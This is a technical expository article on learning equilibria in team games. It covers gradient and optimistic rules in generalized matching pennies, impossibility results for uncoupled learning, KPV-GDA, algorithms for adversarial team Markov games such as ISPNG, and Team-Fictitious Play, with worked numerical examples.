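| OMWU | Current and previous payoff vectors | Current play converges if the equilibrium is unique | η < 1/4 and η < ω/2 |

OMWU needs an extra argument because it can also come to rest at points that are not equilibria. An action with probability 0 keeps probability 0 forever, so every pure profile is a resting point. The proof rules out convergence to non-equilibrium points by showing that some player would have too much regret there.

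The limits on the step size matter because the correction in OGDA and EG pulls play inwards in proportion to η², while the teams' pull towards agreement pushes it outwards in proportion to ηω. If ω is small, a large enough step makes the inward pull stronger. At ω = 0.1 and η = 0.2, the eigenvalues show that nearby play moves closer to equilibrium by about 2% per round under EG and about 4% under OGDA. At ω = 1/2, neither rule is stable near the equilibrium for any step size. So the theorem shows that these rules are unreliable between teams, but large steps can succeed when the penalty is weak.

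The optimistic rules also work in some games between teams. In another test by Kalogiannis and colleagues, two agents tried to imitate data from a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions, while two others tried to tell the imitations from real data. GDA failed to converge, but OGDA and EG found the right mixture.

### Why averaging does not help

In games between teams, low regret no longer guarantees that average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. It guarantees only that the players' joint play, averaged over time, approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over everyone's combined actions such that no player would gain by committing to one fixed action before the draw. This requirement is so weak that some simple symmetric two-player games have coarse correlated equilibria made up entirely of actions that are always worse than some alternative.

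GMP has a coarse correlated equilibrium in which teammates always agree and each team shows heads half the time, independently of the other team. A player who committed to heads would disagree with their teammate half the time and lose ω/2 on average. Players who randomise separately cannot produce this distribution, so it is not a Nash equilibrium.

Averaging each player's own strategy appears to work in GMP, but only because of symmetry. Play circles around the fair coins, so each player's average ends up close to a fair coin. Kalogiannis and colleagues therefore tested a less symmetrical version with ω = 1/2. When A's members both show heads, A now wins 2 against two heads and loses 2 against two tails, instead of winning or losing 1. In their experiment, the averages under all four rules settled at points that were not Nash equilibria. The modified game has a mixed equilibrium, in which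 A's members show heads about 42% of the time and B's members about 53%. The experiment covers only one game, but it is enough to show that averaging is not a dependable remedy.

### What no independent rule can do

Some of these difficulties are not limited to the four rules. In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published a theorem about uncoupled learning, in which players do not know one another's payoff functions. As So and Ma state it, no uncoupled learning process can converge to every Nash equilibrium in a way that survives small disturbances.

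In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2025) stress that Hart and Mas-Colell's original proof concerns rules whose only state is the player's current strategy. In later work, players with extra memory, which they used to forecast payoffs, learned the mixed equilibrium of the game Hart and Mas-Colell had used as their counterexample. OGDA and OMWU have extra memory, unlike GDA, so their failure in GMP needed a separate proof.

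Learning rules with memory can converge to an equilibrium if they are designed for the particular game. Toonsi and Shamma prove that uncoupled rules of this kind exist for any isolated equilibrium in which every player uses every action, provided that a matrix of payoff slopes is invertible, as it is in GMP. The rules converge when play starts near the equilibrium, and they still work after small changes to the payoffs.

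However, no such rule suits every game. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* shows that for every gradient rule with linear memory of this kind, there is a game with a unique mixed equilibrium that the rule does not reach. The 2025 paper goes further with two four-player games that have the same payoff matrices. In one, the players form a ring in which each player's payoff depends on the next player's choice, and in the other they play in pairs. A rule that stably learns the mixed equilibrium of one game cannot learn that of the other, because two stable learning processes of the same size have eigenvalue products of the same sign, and the products for these two games have opposite signs.

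### A repair: KPV-GDA

Kalogiannis and colleagues propose their own rule with memory, which they call (K, P)-vaned gradient descent-ascent, or KPV-GDA. Let z be the list of all players' strategies and G(z) the list of their payoff slopes. Each player also keeps a slowly moving estimate of where their strategy will settle, and θ is the list of these estimates. In every round,

z ← Π[z + ηG(z) + ηK(z − θ)],

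θ ← Π[θ + ηP(z − θ)].

In the simplest version, K multiplies by a negative number k, and P by a small positive number p. The K term pulls each strategy back towards its estimate, while the estimate drifts towards the current strategy. When play settles, z equals θ and the correction is zero, so the rule can come to rest only at a fixed point of GDA. Engineers use this technique, called a washout filter, to stabilise a system whose equilibrium they do not know in advance.

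The pull must be neither too weak nor too strong. Let ρ range over the eigenvalues of H with positive real part, and let α be the largest Re(ρ) and β the smallest |ρ|²/Re(ρ). If H is invertible and β is greater than α, then KPV-GDA converges from nearby for any k between −β and −α, provided p and η are small enough. A pull weaker than α does not stop the growth, and one stronger than β holds the strategies so close to their estimates that strategies and estimates drift away together.

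In GMP, k must lie between −(2ω + 2/ω) and −2ω. For ω = 1/2, the range is −5 to −1, and in the paper's experiment the players reached the equilibrium with k = −1.1 and p = 0.3. Based on the eigenvalues, the equilibrium is stable with these values only if η is below about 0.047. Any k between −4 and −2 meets the condition for every ω, so players who knew they were in some version of GMP could choose k without knowing the exact penalty.

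In other games, the players would need to know more, because α and β come from H at the equilibrium they are trying to find. Kalogiannis and colleagues also prove that suitable matrices K and P exist whenever H is invertible, whatever the step size. But they acknowledge that choosing these matrices could require knowing the equilibrium, and that the resulting rule might not be uncoupled. Both theorems are local, so they don't cover players who start far from the equilibrium.

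The simple version cannot work if ρ is a positive real number, because |ρ|²/Re(ρ) then equals ρ and β cannot exceed α. This is the case in the game where two teammates with no opponent win 1 if their coins match, at the equilibrium where both flip fair coins. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* proves that any gradient rule of the kind it studies must have internally unstable memory if it converges to such an equilibrium. According to Toonsi and Shamma, an unstable memory can stop a player from finding the best response even when payoffs never change. This drawback is hard to justify in the coin game, since the teammates could win every time by both showing heads.

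### Learnable equilibria and collective rationality

So and Ma connect these two observations by asking which mixed equilibria remain stable when all players improve their own payoffs, possibly at different speeds and in different directions. An equilibrium is uniformly stable if the eigenvalues of the linearised learning process are purely imaginary for every combination of speeds and directions. Nearby play then circles the equilibrium with no systematic tendency to leave. Learning cannot also pull play toward the equilibrium for every combination, because the eigenvalues sum to zero.

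Their main theorem states that if every profile in some region around an equilibrium meets this condition, the equilibrium is strategically Pareto optimal, at least compared with nearby profiles. This means that no joint deviation gives every player a higher payoff than they would get by returning alone to their equilibrium strategy.

The subtraction is essential in a zero-sum game, where no change can raise everybody's actual payoff. In matching pennies, the differences are ab for the Matcher and −ab for the Mismatcher, which can never both be positive, so the equilibrium passes the test.

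In GMP, suppose both of A's members play a and both of B's members play b. The differences are then

(ωa² + ab)/2 for each member of A and (ωb² − ab)/2 for each member of B.

With ω = 1/2, a = 0.4 and b = −0.1, A's members each get 0.02 and B's members each get 0.0225. All four players prefer their current lean to returning to a fair coin, and the same holds if both leans shrink in proportion. So the equilibrium of GMP is not strategically Pareto optimal, and by the theorem it cannot lie in a uniformly stable region. The eigenvalues 2ω ± 2i confirm this, since their real part is not zero.

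So and Ma then study smoothed best responses, in which players move gradually towards a softened version of their best reply. A parameter β (unrelated to the one in KPV-GDA) controls the softening, and a smaller β brings the softened reply closer to the true best reply. If a game's only equilibrium lies in a uniformly stable region, all such rules can get arbitrarily close to it, with an error that falls in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. If an equilibrium is not uniformly stable, some of these rules become unstable once β is small enough, however slowly the players move.

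The most common form of softening has players choose each action with probability proportional to exp(payoff/β). In GMP, play that starts near the fair coins then returns to them if β is greater than ω/2 and the players move slowly enough. If β is below ω/2, play moves away from the equilibrium at every learning rate. The convergence at larger β owes much to luck, since heavy softening pushes everyone towards equal probabilities, which are also the equilibrium of GMP.

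## Independent learning against a single opponent (2022–2024)

A team that faces one adversary can learn a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time, provided that the adversary replies to the team's current play before the team members adjust again. Without this turn-taking, learning can still be unstable, as it is in GMP. In the three-pennies game, let a and b be the teammates' leanings towards heads and c the adversary's, on the same −1 to 1 scale as before. The team's payoff is then (1 + ab + ac + bc)/4. If all three players follow the slopes of their own payoffs at once, the eigenvalues at the fair-coin equilibrium include 1/8 ± 0.33i. Play therefore spirals away from equilibrium, and its distance grows about elevenfold with each full rotation. As in GMP, the cause is the product ab, which gives each teammate an incentive to lean the same way as the other.

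### Why a single adversary helps

For a fixed team profile s, the payoff is linear in the adversary's probabilities. The adversary can therefore find a best response by comparing its own actions one by one, whereas the members of an opposing team may have to switch together, as in GMP. Against a best response, the team gets its guarantee,

g(s) = min over the adversary's actions t of u(s, t),

which depends only on the team's strategies. If the adversary always best-responds, all team members are climbing the same hill, much as teammates without an opponent climb their shared payoff. The hill is not concave, so they may stop at a poor resting place. It also has creases where the adversary switches from one action to another.

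### The method for one-shot games

The 2023 paper by Anagnostides and colleagues, which appeared in the journal *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2026, turns this idea into an algorithm called GradientDescentMax. The team members start from any strategies, and each round has four steps:

1. The adversary best-responds to the team's current strategies.
2. Each team member takes one gradient step against that reply and projects the result back onto the set of probability distributions.
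3. A linear program computes a new strategy for the adversary from the team's updated strategies.
4. The algorithm stops if this strategy and the team's form an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium.

The algorithm uses the linear program that extends a team-maxmin profile to an equilibrium, which also works for profiles that are only approximately stationary. It needs this program because a best response to the team need not be an equilibrium strategy. In the three-pennies game, for example, if both team members play fair coins, every adversary strategy is a best response, but only a fair coin gives an equilibrium.

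The guarantee can fall from one round to the next, because a step computed against one reply may cross a crease, where the opponent's best reply changes. The proof therefore tracks a smoothed version of the guarantee, the Moreau envelope. Its value at s is the maximum of g(s′) − ℓ‖s′ − s‖² over all team profiles s′, where ℓ bounds how quickly the payoff gradients change. The subtracted term penalizes profiles far from s.

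Let d be the distance from s to the profile that attains this maximum. A gradient step of size η raises the envelope by about 2ηℓ²d², minus an error of order η². As long as the algorithm has not stopped, d is at least of order ε, because otherwise s would be close enough to stationary for the linear program to produce an ε-approximate equilibrium. If η is a small enough multiple of ε², each round therefore raises the envelope by an amount of order ε⁴. The envelope cannot exceed the largest payoff, so the algorithm stops after at most

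poly(size of the game)/ε⁴

rounds, where "poly" stands for a polynomial.

This makes the method a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) if payoffs are at most polynomially large. For any ε, an FPTAS finds an ε-approximate solution in time polynomial in both the input size and 1/ε. An ordinary polynomial-time approximation scheme only has to be polynomial for each fixed ε, so its running time may grow like n^(1/ε). Anagnostides and colleagues call their method a pseudo-FPTAS in general, because its running-time bound also grows with the largest payoff.

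An FPTAS suits rough answers better than precise ones. Each tenfold reduction in ε, such as from 0.1 to 0.01, multiplies the bound on the number of rounds by 10,000. The problem's CLS-completeness, a form of computational hardness, makes it unlikely that any method can avoid a steep increase in computation as ε shrinks.

The bound depends on the total number of actions, which is much smaller than the number of action combinations. The algorithm can exploit this only if the game has a compact description that lets it compute expected payoffs without listing every combination.

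The method also covers some games in which the team members' payoffs differ. In one of the paper's examples, drivers choose routes through a road network while an adversary picks which of several delay functions applies to each road. The drivers' costs have a potential function, so the drivers behave like a team minimising that function against an adversary who maximises it. However, the running time grows with the number of routes, which can be exponential in the size of the network.

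The method still applies to several adversaries who share a secret signal, but its running time grows exponentially with their number. Maddila and colleagues extended the FPTAS to several adversaries who act independently. They also ran the first empirical tests of this family of algorithms, with one adversary and with several, and reported that it scales to many adversaries.

### The three-pennies game, round by round

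If the teammates show heads with probabilities x and y, their guarantee is min{xy, (1 − x)(1 − y)}. When x + y is below 1, xy is smaller, so the adversary shows heads. Each teammate's advantage from heads then equals the other's probability of heads, so x rises by ηy and y by ηx. When x + y is above 1, the adversary shows tails, and x falls by η(1 − y) and y by η(1 − x).

Whichever side the adversary shows, the difference x − y shrinks by a factor of 1 − η. The sum x + y meanwhile moves towards 1, then hovers within η of it as the adversary switches back and forth. When the sum is exactly 1, the guarantee equals (1 − (x − y)²)/4, so it climbs towards 1/4 as the teammates' strategies converge. With η = 0.01, a start far from the fair coins goes as follows:

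| Round | First teammate shows heads | Second teammate shows heads | Team's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 81% | 18% | 0.15 |
| 50 | 71% | 29% | 0.20 |
| 100 | 62% | 37% | 0.23 |

From round 300 onwards, the guarantee stays within 0.006 of 1/4.

If both teammates start at "always heads", the algorithm stops immediately at the equilibrium worth nothing to the team, because that profile is stationary.

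A start near this point can end almost as badly because of the stopping rule. Suppose both teammates start by showing heads 99% of the time and ε = 0.01. After one round, the linear program sets the adversary's probability of heads to about 1%. Neither teammate can then gain by switching, and the adversary would gain slightly less than 0.01 by always showing tails, so the algorithm stops with the team winning about 1% of the time. With ε = 0.009 it would continue, and after about 390 rounds x + y would reach 1, with each teammate showing heads nearly half the time.

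The method is therefore guaranteed to find a Nash equilibrium, but not necessarily the TME, which is NP-hard to approximate. In the three-pennies game, a team could try several random starts and keep the best result, but in larger games the starts that lead to the TME may be rare.

### Games with states

Most learning problems last longer than one round. In a Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, all players choose actions simultaneously at each step, and these actions and the current state determine their rewards and the probabilities of the next state. A reward received h steps later counts γ^h times as much, where the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.99, about the next hundred steps matter most. A stationary policy gives a player a probability distribution over actions that depends only on the current state.

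In an adversarial team Markov game, n players receive the same reward and one adversary receives the opposite. Two-player zero-sum games and purely cooperative games are special cases, as they are in the one-shot setting. The two robots that push an object towards a guarded door play a game of this kind if a win gives a reward of 1 and later wins count for less.

In a game with states, the adversary's payoff is no longer linear in its own strategy, which was the property that made its side simple. Suppose that in some state the adversary can stay, which pays 1 and keeps the game in that state, or leave, which pays 0 and ends the game. If it stays with probability p at each step, its expected total payoff is p/(1 − γp), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 this is 10 for p = 1 and 0 for p = 0, but only about 0.91 for p = 1/2, because the adversary is then likely to leave within a few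 steps.

Even so, the adversary can compute a best response efficiently. Once the team's policies are fixed, the adversary faces a Markov decision process, a single-agent planning problem that standard algorithms solve quickly.

A 2022 follow-up to the one-shot method, by Fivos Kalogiannis and colleagues, uses this to find stationary equilibria. Each team member starts with some policy. In every round the adversary best-responds, and each member then takes a step along its own policy gradient, the slope of the team's expected total reward with respect to that member's action probabilities. After enough rounds the team has an approximately stationary profile, and a linear program recovers the adversary's equilibrium policy.

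The last step is harder to justify than in one-shot games. In *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games*, Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas (2024) explain that the proof uses the Lagrange multipliers of a nonlinear program, which measure how much its optimum would improve if each constraint were slightly relaxed. In a one-shot game, the adversary's equilibrium probabilities are multipliers, one for each of its actions.

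The whole computation takes time polynomial in the number of states, the total number of actions, 1/(1 − γ) and 1/ε. However, constructing the linear program requires complete knowledge of the rewards and of how actions change the state, so players who learn only from experience cannot do it.

### Learning from samples

Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas give an algorithm, Independent Stochastic Policy-Nested-Gradient (ISPNG), that does not use the linear program. Agents see the current state and their own rewards but not one another's actions.

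The adversary's problem becomes linear again if we describe its behaviour by visits instead of probabilities. For each state and each of the adversary's actions, let λ be the expected number of times the adversary takes that action in that state, weighting a visit after h steps by γ^h. The adversary's expected total reward is the sum of each λ times the corresponding reward, so it is linear in λ. In the example above, λ for staying is p/(1 − γp), which equals the total reward. Averaging the visits of "always stay" and "always leave" gives the visits of an adversary who stays with probability 0.91, and this adversary earns the average reward of 5.

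When the team's policies are fixed and the game can start in any state, each policy of the adversary corresponds to exactly one list of visits. The analysis can therefore use visits even though the adversary adjusts probabilities, which is why the paper calls the problem "hidden concave".

The algorithm subtracts (ν/2)‖λ‖² from the adversary's reward, where ν is a small positive number. The original linear objective may have many best replies, but this penalty leaves exactly one, which makes the team's guarantee differentiable.

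In the three-pennies game, which has one state and lasts one round, the visits are simply the adversary's probabilities z and 1 − z. The penalised best reply is

z = 1/2 + (1 − x − y)/(2ν),

cut off at 0 and 1. With ν = 0.1, an adversary facing x + y = 1.02 shows heads 40% of the time instead of never. When both teammates toss fair coins, the reply is a fair coin, which is the equilibrium strategy that previously needed a linear program. The back-and-forth also disappears. With η = 0.01, the gap between x + y and 1 shrinks by 9% per round once it is smaller than ν. The penalty has to be small, since with ν above 1 the adversary would react too weakly and the gap would grow.

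ISPNG starts every player with equal probabilities for all actions. In the three-pennies game this starting point happens to be the TME, but in other games the algorithm may end at a poor equilibrium.

In each outer round, the team holds its policies fixed while the adversary runs an inner loop of policy-gradient steps on its penalised reward. The adversary estimates its visits and its gradient from sampled runs of play (trajectories). Then the adversary holds its policy fixed, and each team member estimates its own gradient from new trajectories and takes one step. All players keep a small minimum probability on every action, because a player gets no information about an action it never tries.

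The team members cannot compute their gradients exactly, even with unlimited data, because their policies affect the adversary's penalty by changing which states occur, and they cannot see the adversary's actions. The resulting error is at most proportional to ν, so ν must shrink in proportion to ε.

**Why the bound is large.** A smaller ν makes the adversary's reply more sensitive. The team's policies also limit which visits the adversary can achieve. The combined effect is that when the team's policies change by a distance D, the proof can bound the change in the adversary's reply only by a multiple of √D/ν. A change of 0.0001 in the team's play may thus shift the reply by a multiple of 0.01. The team's gradient inherits this roughness, and gradient steps on such a function need about 1/ε³ rounds. The dependence on ν adds a factor of 1/ν², or about 1/ε². The main bounds grow as follows,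 ignoring logarithmic factors:

| Quantity | Growth as ε shrinks |
|---|---|
| Outer rounds | 1/ε⁵ |
| Trajectories for each team step | 1/ε³ |
| Inner steps by the adversary per outer round | 1/ε⁵ |
| Trajectories for each inner step | 1/ε⁶ |

Multiplying the number of outer rounds by the adversary's sampling gives about 1/ε¹⁶ trajectories, so halving ε multiplies the bound by about 65,000. The bounds are also polynomial in the number of states, the total number of actions, 1/(1 − γ), and the inverse of the smallest starting probability of any state. The output is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in expectation.

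These bounds show that the sample complexity is polynomial, but they are too large to be useful estimates of the data needed. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the number of outer rounds times the number of trajectories per inner step already exceeds 10⁹⁰. A learner may need far less data in practice, since the proof allows for the worst case at every stage.

Getting from a stationary point to an equilibrium relies on gradient domination, which means that if no small change to a player's policy helps much, then no large change does either. This can hold even though a player's value in a Markov game is not concave in that player's policy. For the property to hold with a useful constant, play must reach every state often enough, which is why the algorithm requires every state to be a possible starting point.

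### How independent the learners are

| | One-shot method (2023) | Markov method (2022) | ISPNG (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a team member uses | Its own payoff vector against the adversary's reply | Its own policy gradient | States, and its own actions and rewards |
| What the adversary does | Best-responds in every round | Best-responds in every round | Learns an approximate best response before every team step |
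| Source of the adversary's equilibrium strategy | Linear program in every round | Linear program at the end | The penalised reply itself |
| Who needs to know the game | Whoever solves the linear program | Whoever solves the linear program | Nobody |

In all three methods, team members update their strategies without seeing one another's. But the one-shot and 2022 methods need someone who knows the team's final strategies and the whole game, so they are better seen as ways to compute an equilibrium than as ways for separate agents to learn one.

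ISPNG comes much closer. Kalogiannis and colleagues say it involves "almost" no communication, with the qualifier "almost" because the players must take turns. They can follow a timetable fixed in advance, but everyone needs the same one, and each side has to wait while the other gathers data. The algorithm also returns the policies from its best round instead of its last, so the players have to agree on which round that was.

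The bigger limitation is that the convergence theorem applies only if the adversary also follows the method. A real opponent has no reason to stick to the timetable, accept a penalty on its rewards, or keep its strategy fixed while the team takes its samples. The method therefore fits best when the same developer trains both sides, for example to prepare a team of robots for an attacker.

Kalogiannis and colleagues leave open whether a method in which both sides update continually, at different speeds, could replace the nested loops. The three-pennies game suggests that different speeds alone would not be enough. Without the penalty, play near the fair coins spirals away from them however fast the adversary updates. With a penalty of ν = 0.1, the fair coins become stable once the adversary updates more than five times as fast as the teammates. This calculation covers only small deviations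 in a single game.

### What independent learners reach in general Markov games

Outside zero-sum and cooperative games, the guarantees are weaker. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) studies games in which players' rewards need not be related. The players cannot observe one another's policies, rewards or random choices, have no shared signal, and all update at the same time. If everyone runs the proposed algorithm, the average of their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker requirement than a Nash equilibrium.

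Learning is difficult because a change in one player's early choices alters which states everyone reaches later. The algorithm therefore uses small learning rates for early steps and larger ones for later steps, so that later decisions can adapt while earlier ones change slowly. In a game of H steps, its error after T repetitions falls like T^(−3/(3H+1)). Halving the error takes about 2.5 times as many repetitions when H = 1 and about 1,300 times as many when H = 10.

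With discounting, the players can ignore the distant future. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the algorithm plans only 51 steps ahead. The required horizon grows like log(1/ε), so the total work is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any polynomial in 1/ε but slower than an exponential. The work remains quasi-polynomial when each player sees only the states and its own actions and costs, provided that play reaches every state with some minimum probability.

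Yorulmaz and colleagues also show that a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely. They assume that EndOfALine, a standard problem that is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, takes exponential time. Under this assumption, for every fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a short list of independent policy profiles whose average is an accurate coarse correlated equilibrium. The proof encodes an arbitrary two-player game in a Markov game, so that such a list would reveal a Nash equilibrium of the two-player game. The result applies even to a central computer that knows the whole game, so the problem is hard even when the players are not isolated.

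Adversarial team games avoid this barrier because a single value function describes every player's incentives, up to its sign, and the team can improve its guaranteed value step by step. ISPNG therefore reaches a stronger kind of equilibrium with polynomial complexity, while the method of Yorulmaz and colleagues covers far more games and doesn't require turn-taking.

The difference between the two kinds of equilibrium matters for a team. In the three-pennies game, independent learners could reach a coarse correlated equilibrium worth 1/2 on average by both showing heads in some rounds and both showing tails in others. But once learning ends, two teammates without a shared signal cannot randomize together in this way.

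## Team-fictitious play: learning to act as one team (2024)

Teammates can coordinate during learning by watching one another. Donmez and colleagues built a learning rule on this idea, called Team-Fictitious Play (Team-FP). Each agent responds to the average past play of the opposing teams and to the latest actions of its own teammates, without sending messages or using a shared random signal. If everyone follows the rule, the teams' average play comes close to a team-Nash equilibrium (TNE), at which no team can gain by changing its joint strategy.

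### Fictitious play, and why it fails inside a team

In fictitious play, each player best-responds to the average of the others' past play. It is called fictitious because players act as if the others had a fixed strategy, although they are adapting too. The method still converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

In the smoothed version, players use a softmax response, picking each action with probability proportional to exp(payoff/τ). The lower the temperature τ, the less often they pick an action other than the best one.

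A teammate's average past play can be a poor guide to what they will do next. Suppose two teammates want their coins to match, and each shows the side that the other has shown more often. At the start, the first expects heads from the second, the second expects tails from the first, and each expectation counts as half an observation. In round 1 they therefore show heads and tails. The first has now seen tails once, which outweighs the initial expectation of heads, and switches to tails. The second switches to heads for the same reason. They keep swapping sides and never match, although each shows heads half the time on average.

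### Log-linear learning

Log-linear learning avoids this trap by having players respond to the others' latest actions instead of their averages, and by letting only one randomly chosen player revise its action in each round. That player uses a softmax response, while the rest repeat their previous actions.

As Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an $\epsilon$-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, explain, this rule has a simple long-run behaviour in a potential game, where one function Φ captures every player's incentive to switch. The share of rounds that the players spend on a joint action a is

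exp(Φ(a)/τ) / (sum of exp(Φ(b)/τ) over all joint actions b).

The formula comes from a balance between moves. When two joint actions differ in one player's choice, the chance of moving from either one to the other is proportional to exp(Φ/τ) at the destination. With the shares above, moves in the two directions are equally frequent, so the shares stay the same.

In the earlier example, two teammates earn 3 if both show tails, 1 if both show heads and 0 otherwise. If they take turns and switch only when it strictly improves their payoff, they never leave both heads once they reach it. With log-linear learning at τ = 0.5, they spend 97.7% of rounds at both tails in the long run, wherever they start. They can leave both heads because when one teammate occasionally switches to tails by "mistake", the other gains by following. Many learning rules reach some equilibrium of a potential game, but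 according to Maddux and colleagues, log-linear learning is the only one known to reach the equilibrium with the highest potential.

### The Team-FP rule

Team-FP uses fictitious play between teams and log-linear learning within them. Each agent starts with an arbitrary guess π about the joint strategy of each opposing team, and then repeats these steps:

1. In each team, one randomly chosen member revises. This member works out the expected payoff of each of its actions, assuming that its teammates will repeat their last actions and that each opposing team will play according to π. It then draws an action from the softmax response.
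2. Every other member repeats its last action.
3. All agents observe what the opposing teams did and move their beliefs towards it: π ← π + α(a − π), where a is the opposing team's latest joint action, written as a distribution with all its probability on that action.

If the step size α is 1/(k + 1) in round k, counting from 0, then π is the plain average of the opposing team's past play. Other step sizes work if they shrink at a suitable rate and never give a newer observation more weight than an older one.

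The first step requires a way to pick one member of the team. Independent Team-FP avoids this by letting each member revise with probability δ in each round, independently of the others. Team-FP reduces to smoothed fictitious play when each team has one agent, and to log-linear learning when there is only one team.

### The three-pennies game

Suppose the adversary has shown heads 60% of the time, the teammates expect this to continue, and τ = 0.1. Against this belief, both heads is worth 0.6 to the team, both tails 0.4 and a mismatch 0. The long-run shares follow from the formula above:

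| Team's joint action | Expected payoff | exp(payoff/τ) | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 0.6 | 403.4 | 87.7% |
| Both tails | 0.4 | 54.6 | 11.9% |
| Heads, tails | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Tails, heads | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |

The team earns 0.574 on average, 0.026 less than the best possible 0.6. Softmax shares maximise the expected payoff plus τ times the entropy, a measure of randomness that lies between 0 and the natural logarithm of the number of joint actions. Always playing the best joint action has zero entropy, so the softmax payoff can fall short of the best by at most τ times the entropy of the softmax shares. With τ = 0.1 and four joint actions, the loss can be at most 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.139, well above the actual 0.026.

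The teammates' coins match in more than 99% of rounds because whichever teammate revises almost always copies the other. When both coins show heads, the reviser switches to tails with probability 0.25%. After a mismatch, the next reviser copies the other with probability at least 98%. The teammates coordinate by remembering the last round instead of using a shared coin, as they would in a team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation (TMECor).

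This correlation becomes valuable when the adversary learns too. The two sides' learning rules are in balance when the adversary's average play is half heads and half tails, and the team plays two heads 49.7% of the time and two tails 49.7% of the time. The team then wins 49.7% of rounds, nearly twice the 25% that its members can guarantee by randomizing independently.

In generalized matching pennies (GMP) with a penalty of ω = 1/2, a team's expected payoff is 1/2 higher when its members agree than when they disagree, if the other team favors neither side. At τ = 0.1, the members of each team therefore disagree in 0.7% of rounds when the two rules are in balance. The same incentive to agree pushed gradient learners away from the equilibrium of four fair coins. Team-FP doesn't contradict the earlier failure theorem, because its agents use more information and aim for a different equilibrium,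 which only their average play needs to approach.

### Zero-sum potential team games

Donmez and colleagues prove their result for zero-sum potential team games, which meet three conditions:

- Whatever the other teams do, the members of each team m are playing a potential game, with potential φᵐ.
- The teams' potentials add up to zero for every combination of actions.
- Each potential is a sum of terms, each of which depends on the actions of team m and one other team.

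Teammates may therefore have different payoffs, and the players' payoffs need not add up to zero. When the team wins in the three-pennies game, the two teammates get 1 each and the adversary gets −1, so the payoffs add up to 1. The potentials, 1 for the team and −1 for the adversary, still add up to zero.

The third condition requires the game between teams to be a polymatrix game, in which payoffs are sums of two-player interactions and each team counts as one player. Any game between two teams meets this condition automatically. The condition matters with three or more teams, because requiring payoffs to sum to zero then restricts the game very little. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a dummy player who has only one action and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total.

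In symbols, the team-Nash gap is

TNG(π) = sum over teams m of [max over μ of φᵐ(μ, π⁻ᵐ) − φᵐ(π)].

Here μ is any joint strategy for team m, and π⁻ᵐ is what the other teams do. The gap is 0 exactly at a TNE. When the players in the three-pennies game flip three separate fair coins, the gap is 1/4, which is what the teammates could gain by both always showing heads. The potentials sum to zero, so the φᵐ(π) terms cancel and the gap equals the sum of what each team could earn by best-responding to the others' averages.

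### The theorem and the frozen-beliefs proof

If every agent follows Team-FP, the team-Nash gap of the teams' average play satisfies, with probability 1,

long-run TNG(π) ≤ τ ln |A|,

where |A| is the number of joint actions of all players together. In the three-pennies game with τ = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 × ln 8 = 0.208. When only one team learns and the others keep to a fixed strategy, the learning team's own gap is at most τ times the logarithm of the number of its own joint actions, which gives the 0.139 above.

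The bound grows with the number of players, so larger teams need a lower temperature for the same guarantee. For 27 players with two actions each, the bound is 1.87 at τ = 0.1.

The proof is difficult because the formula for log-linear learning assumes fixed payoffs, whereas each team's payoffs drift as its opponents learn. Donmez and colleagues split the rounds into epochs of T rounds, which the agents are unaware of, and compare actual play with an imaginary version in which beliefs change only at the end of each epoch.

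If beliefs were frozen during an epoch, each team would run ordinary log-linear learning, and its play would approach the softmax response of a single player who controls the whole team. Actual play stays close to this frozen-belief play partly because beliefs can move by at most a multiple of Tα within an epoch, and α shrinks to 0. Softmax also gives every action a positive probability, so if actual and frozen-belief play differ, they soon coincide by chance and then tend to stay together. The remaining error comes from the start of each epoch, when the team has not yet adjusted to the new beliefs, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

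From one epoch to the next, the teams therefore behave like single players using smoothed fictitious play, apart from a small error. The last step tracks a smoothed version of the team-Nash gap,

L(π) = sum over m of max over μ of [φᵐ(μ, π⁻ᵐ) + τ × entropy of μ].

In continuous time, L falls at a rate of at least L − τ ln |A|, minus an error term, until it is about τ ln |A| or less. This step requires the potentials to sum to zero and to split into pairwise terms. L is never smaller than the team-Nash gap, so the bound follows. A large enough T makes the error as small as desired.

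For Independent Team-FP, the bound has an extra term, |𝒯|² φ̄ Λ(δ), where |𝒯| is the number of teams and φ̄ is the largest absolute value of any pairwise potential. Λ(δ) bounds how much the long-run shares change when several teammates may revise at once, and it goes to 0 as δ goes to 0. *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (Donmez, Unlu and Sayin, 2023), which introduced the frozen-scenario argument, gives a formula for Λ(δ).

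The formula is far too pessimistic to be a useful guide. In the three-pennies example, it gives no information unless δ is below one in ten billion. Direct calculation shows that even δ = 0.5 lowers the team's payoff only from 0.574 to 0.572. The loss is larger when teammates revise very frequently. As δ approaches 1, mismatched teammates usually both switch and remain mismatched, so they disagree in 21% of rounds and earn only 0.47.

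### Experiments

Donmez and colleagues averaged every simulation over ten runs. Most used τ = 0.1, and some ran for as long as a million rounds. Their standard game has two teams of four agents.

One experiment measured how a lack of explicit coordination affects a team. The agents in each team acted alone, in two pairs that each behaved as one agent, or as a single unit. All three arrangements converged, but the gap fell fastest when each team acted as a single unit and slowest when the agents acted alone.

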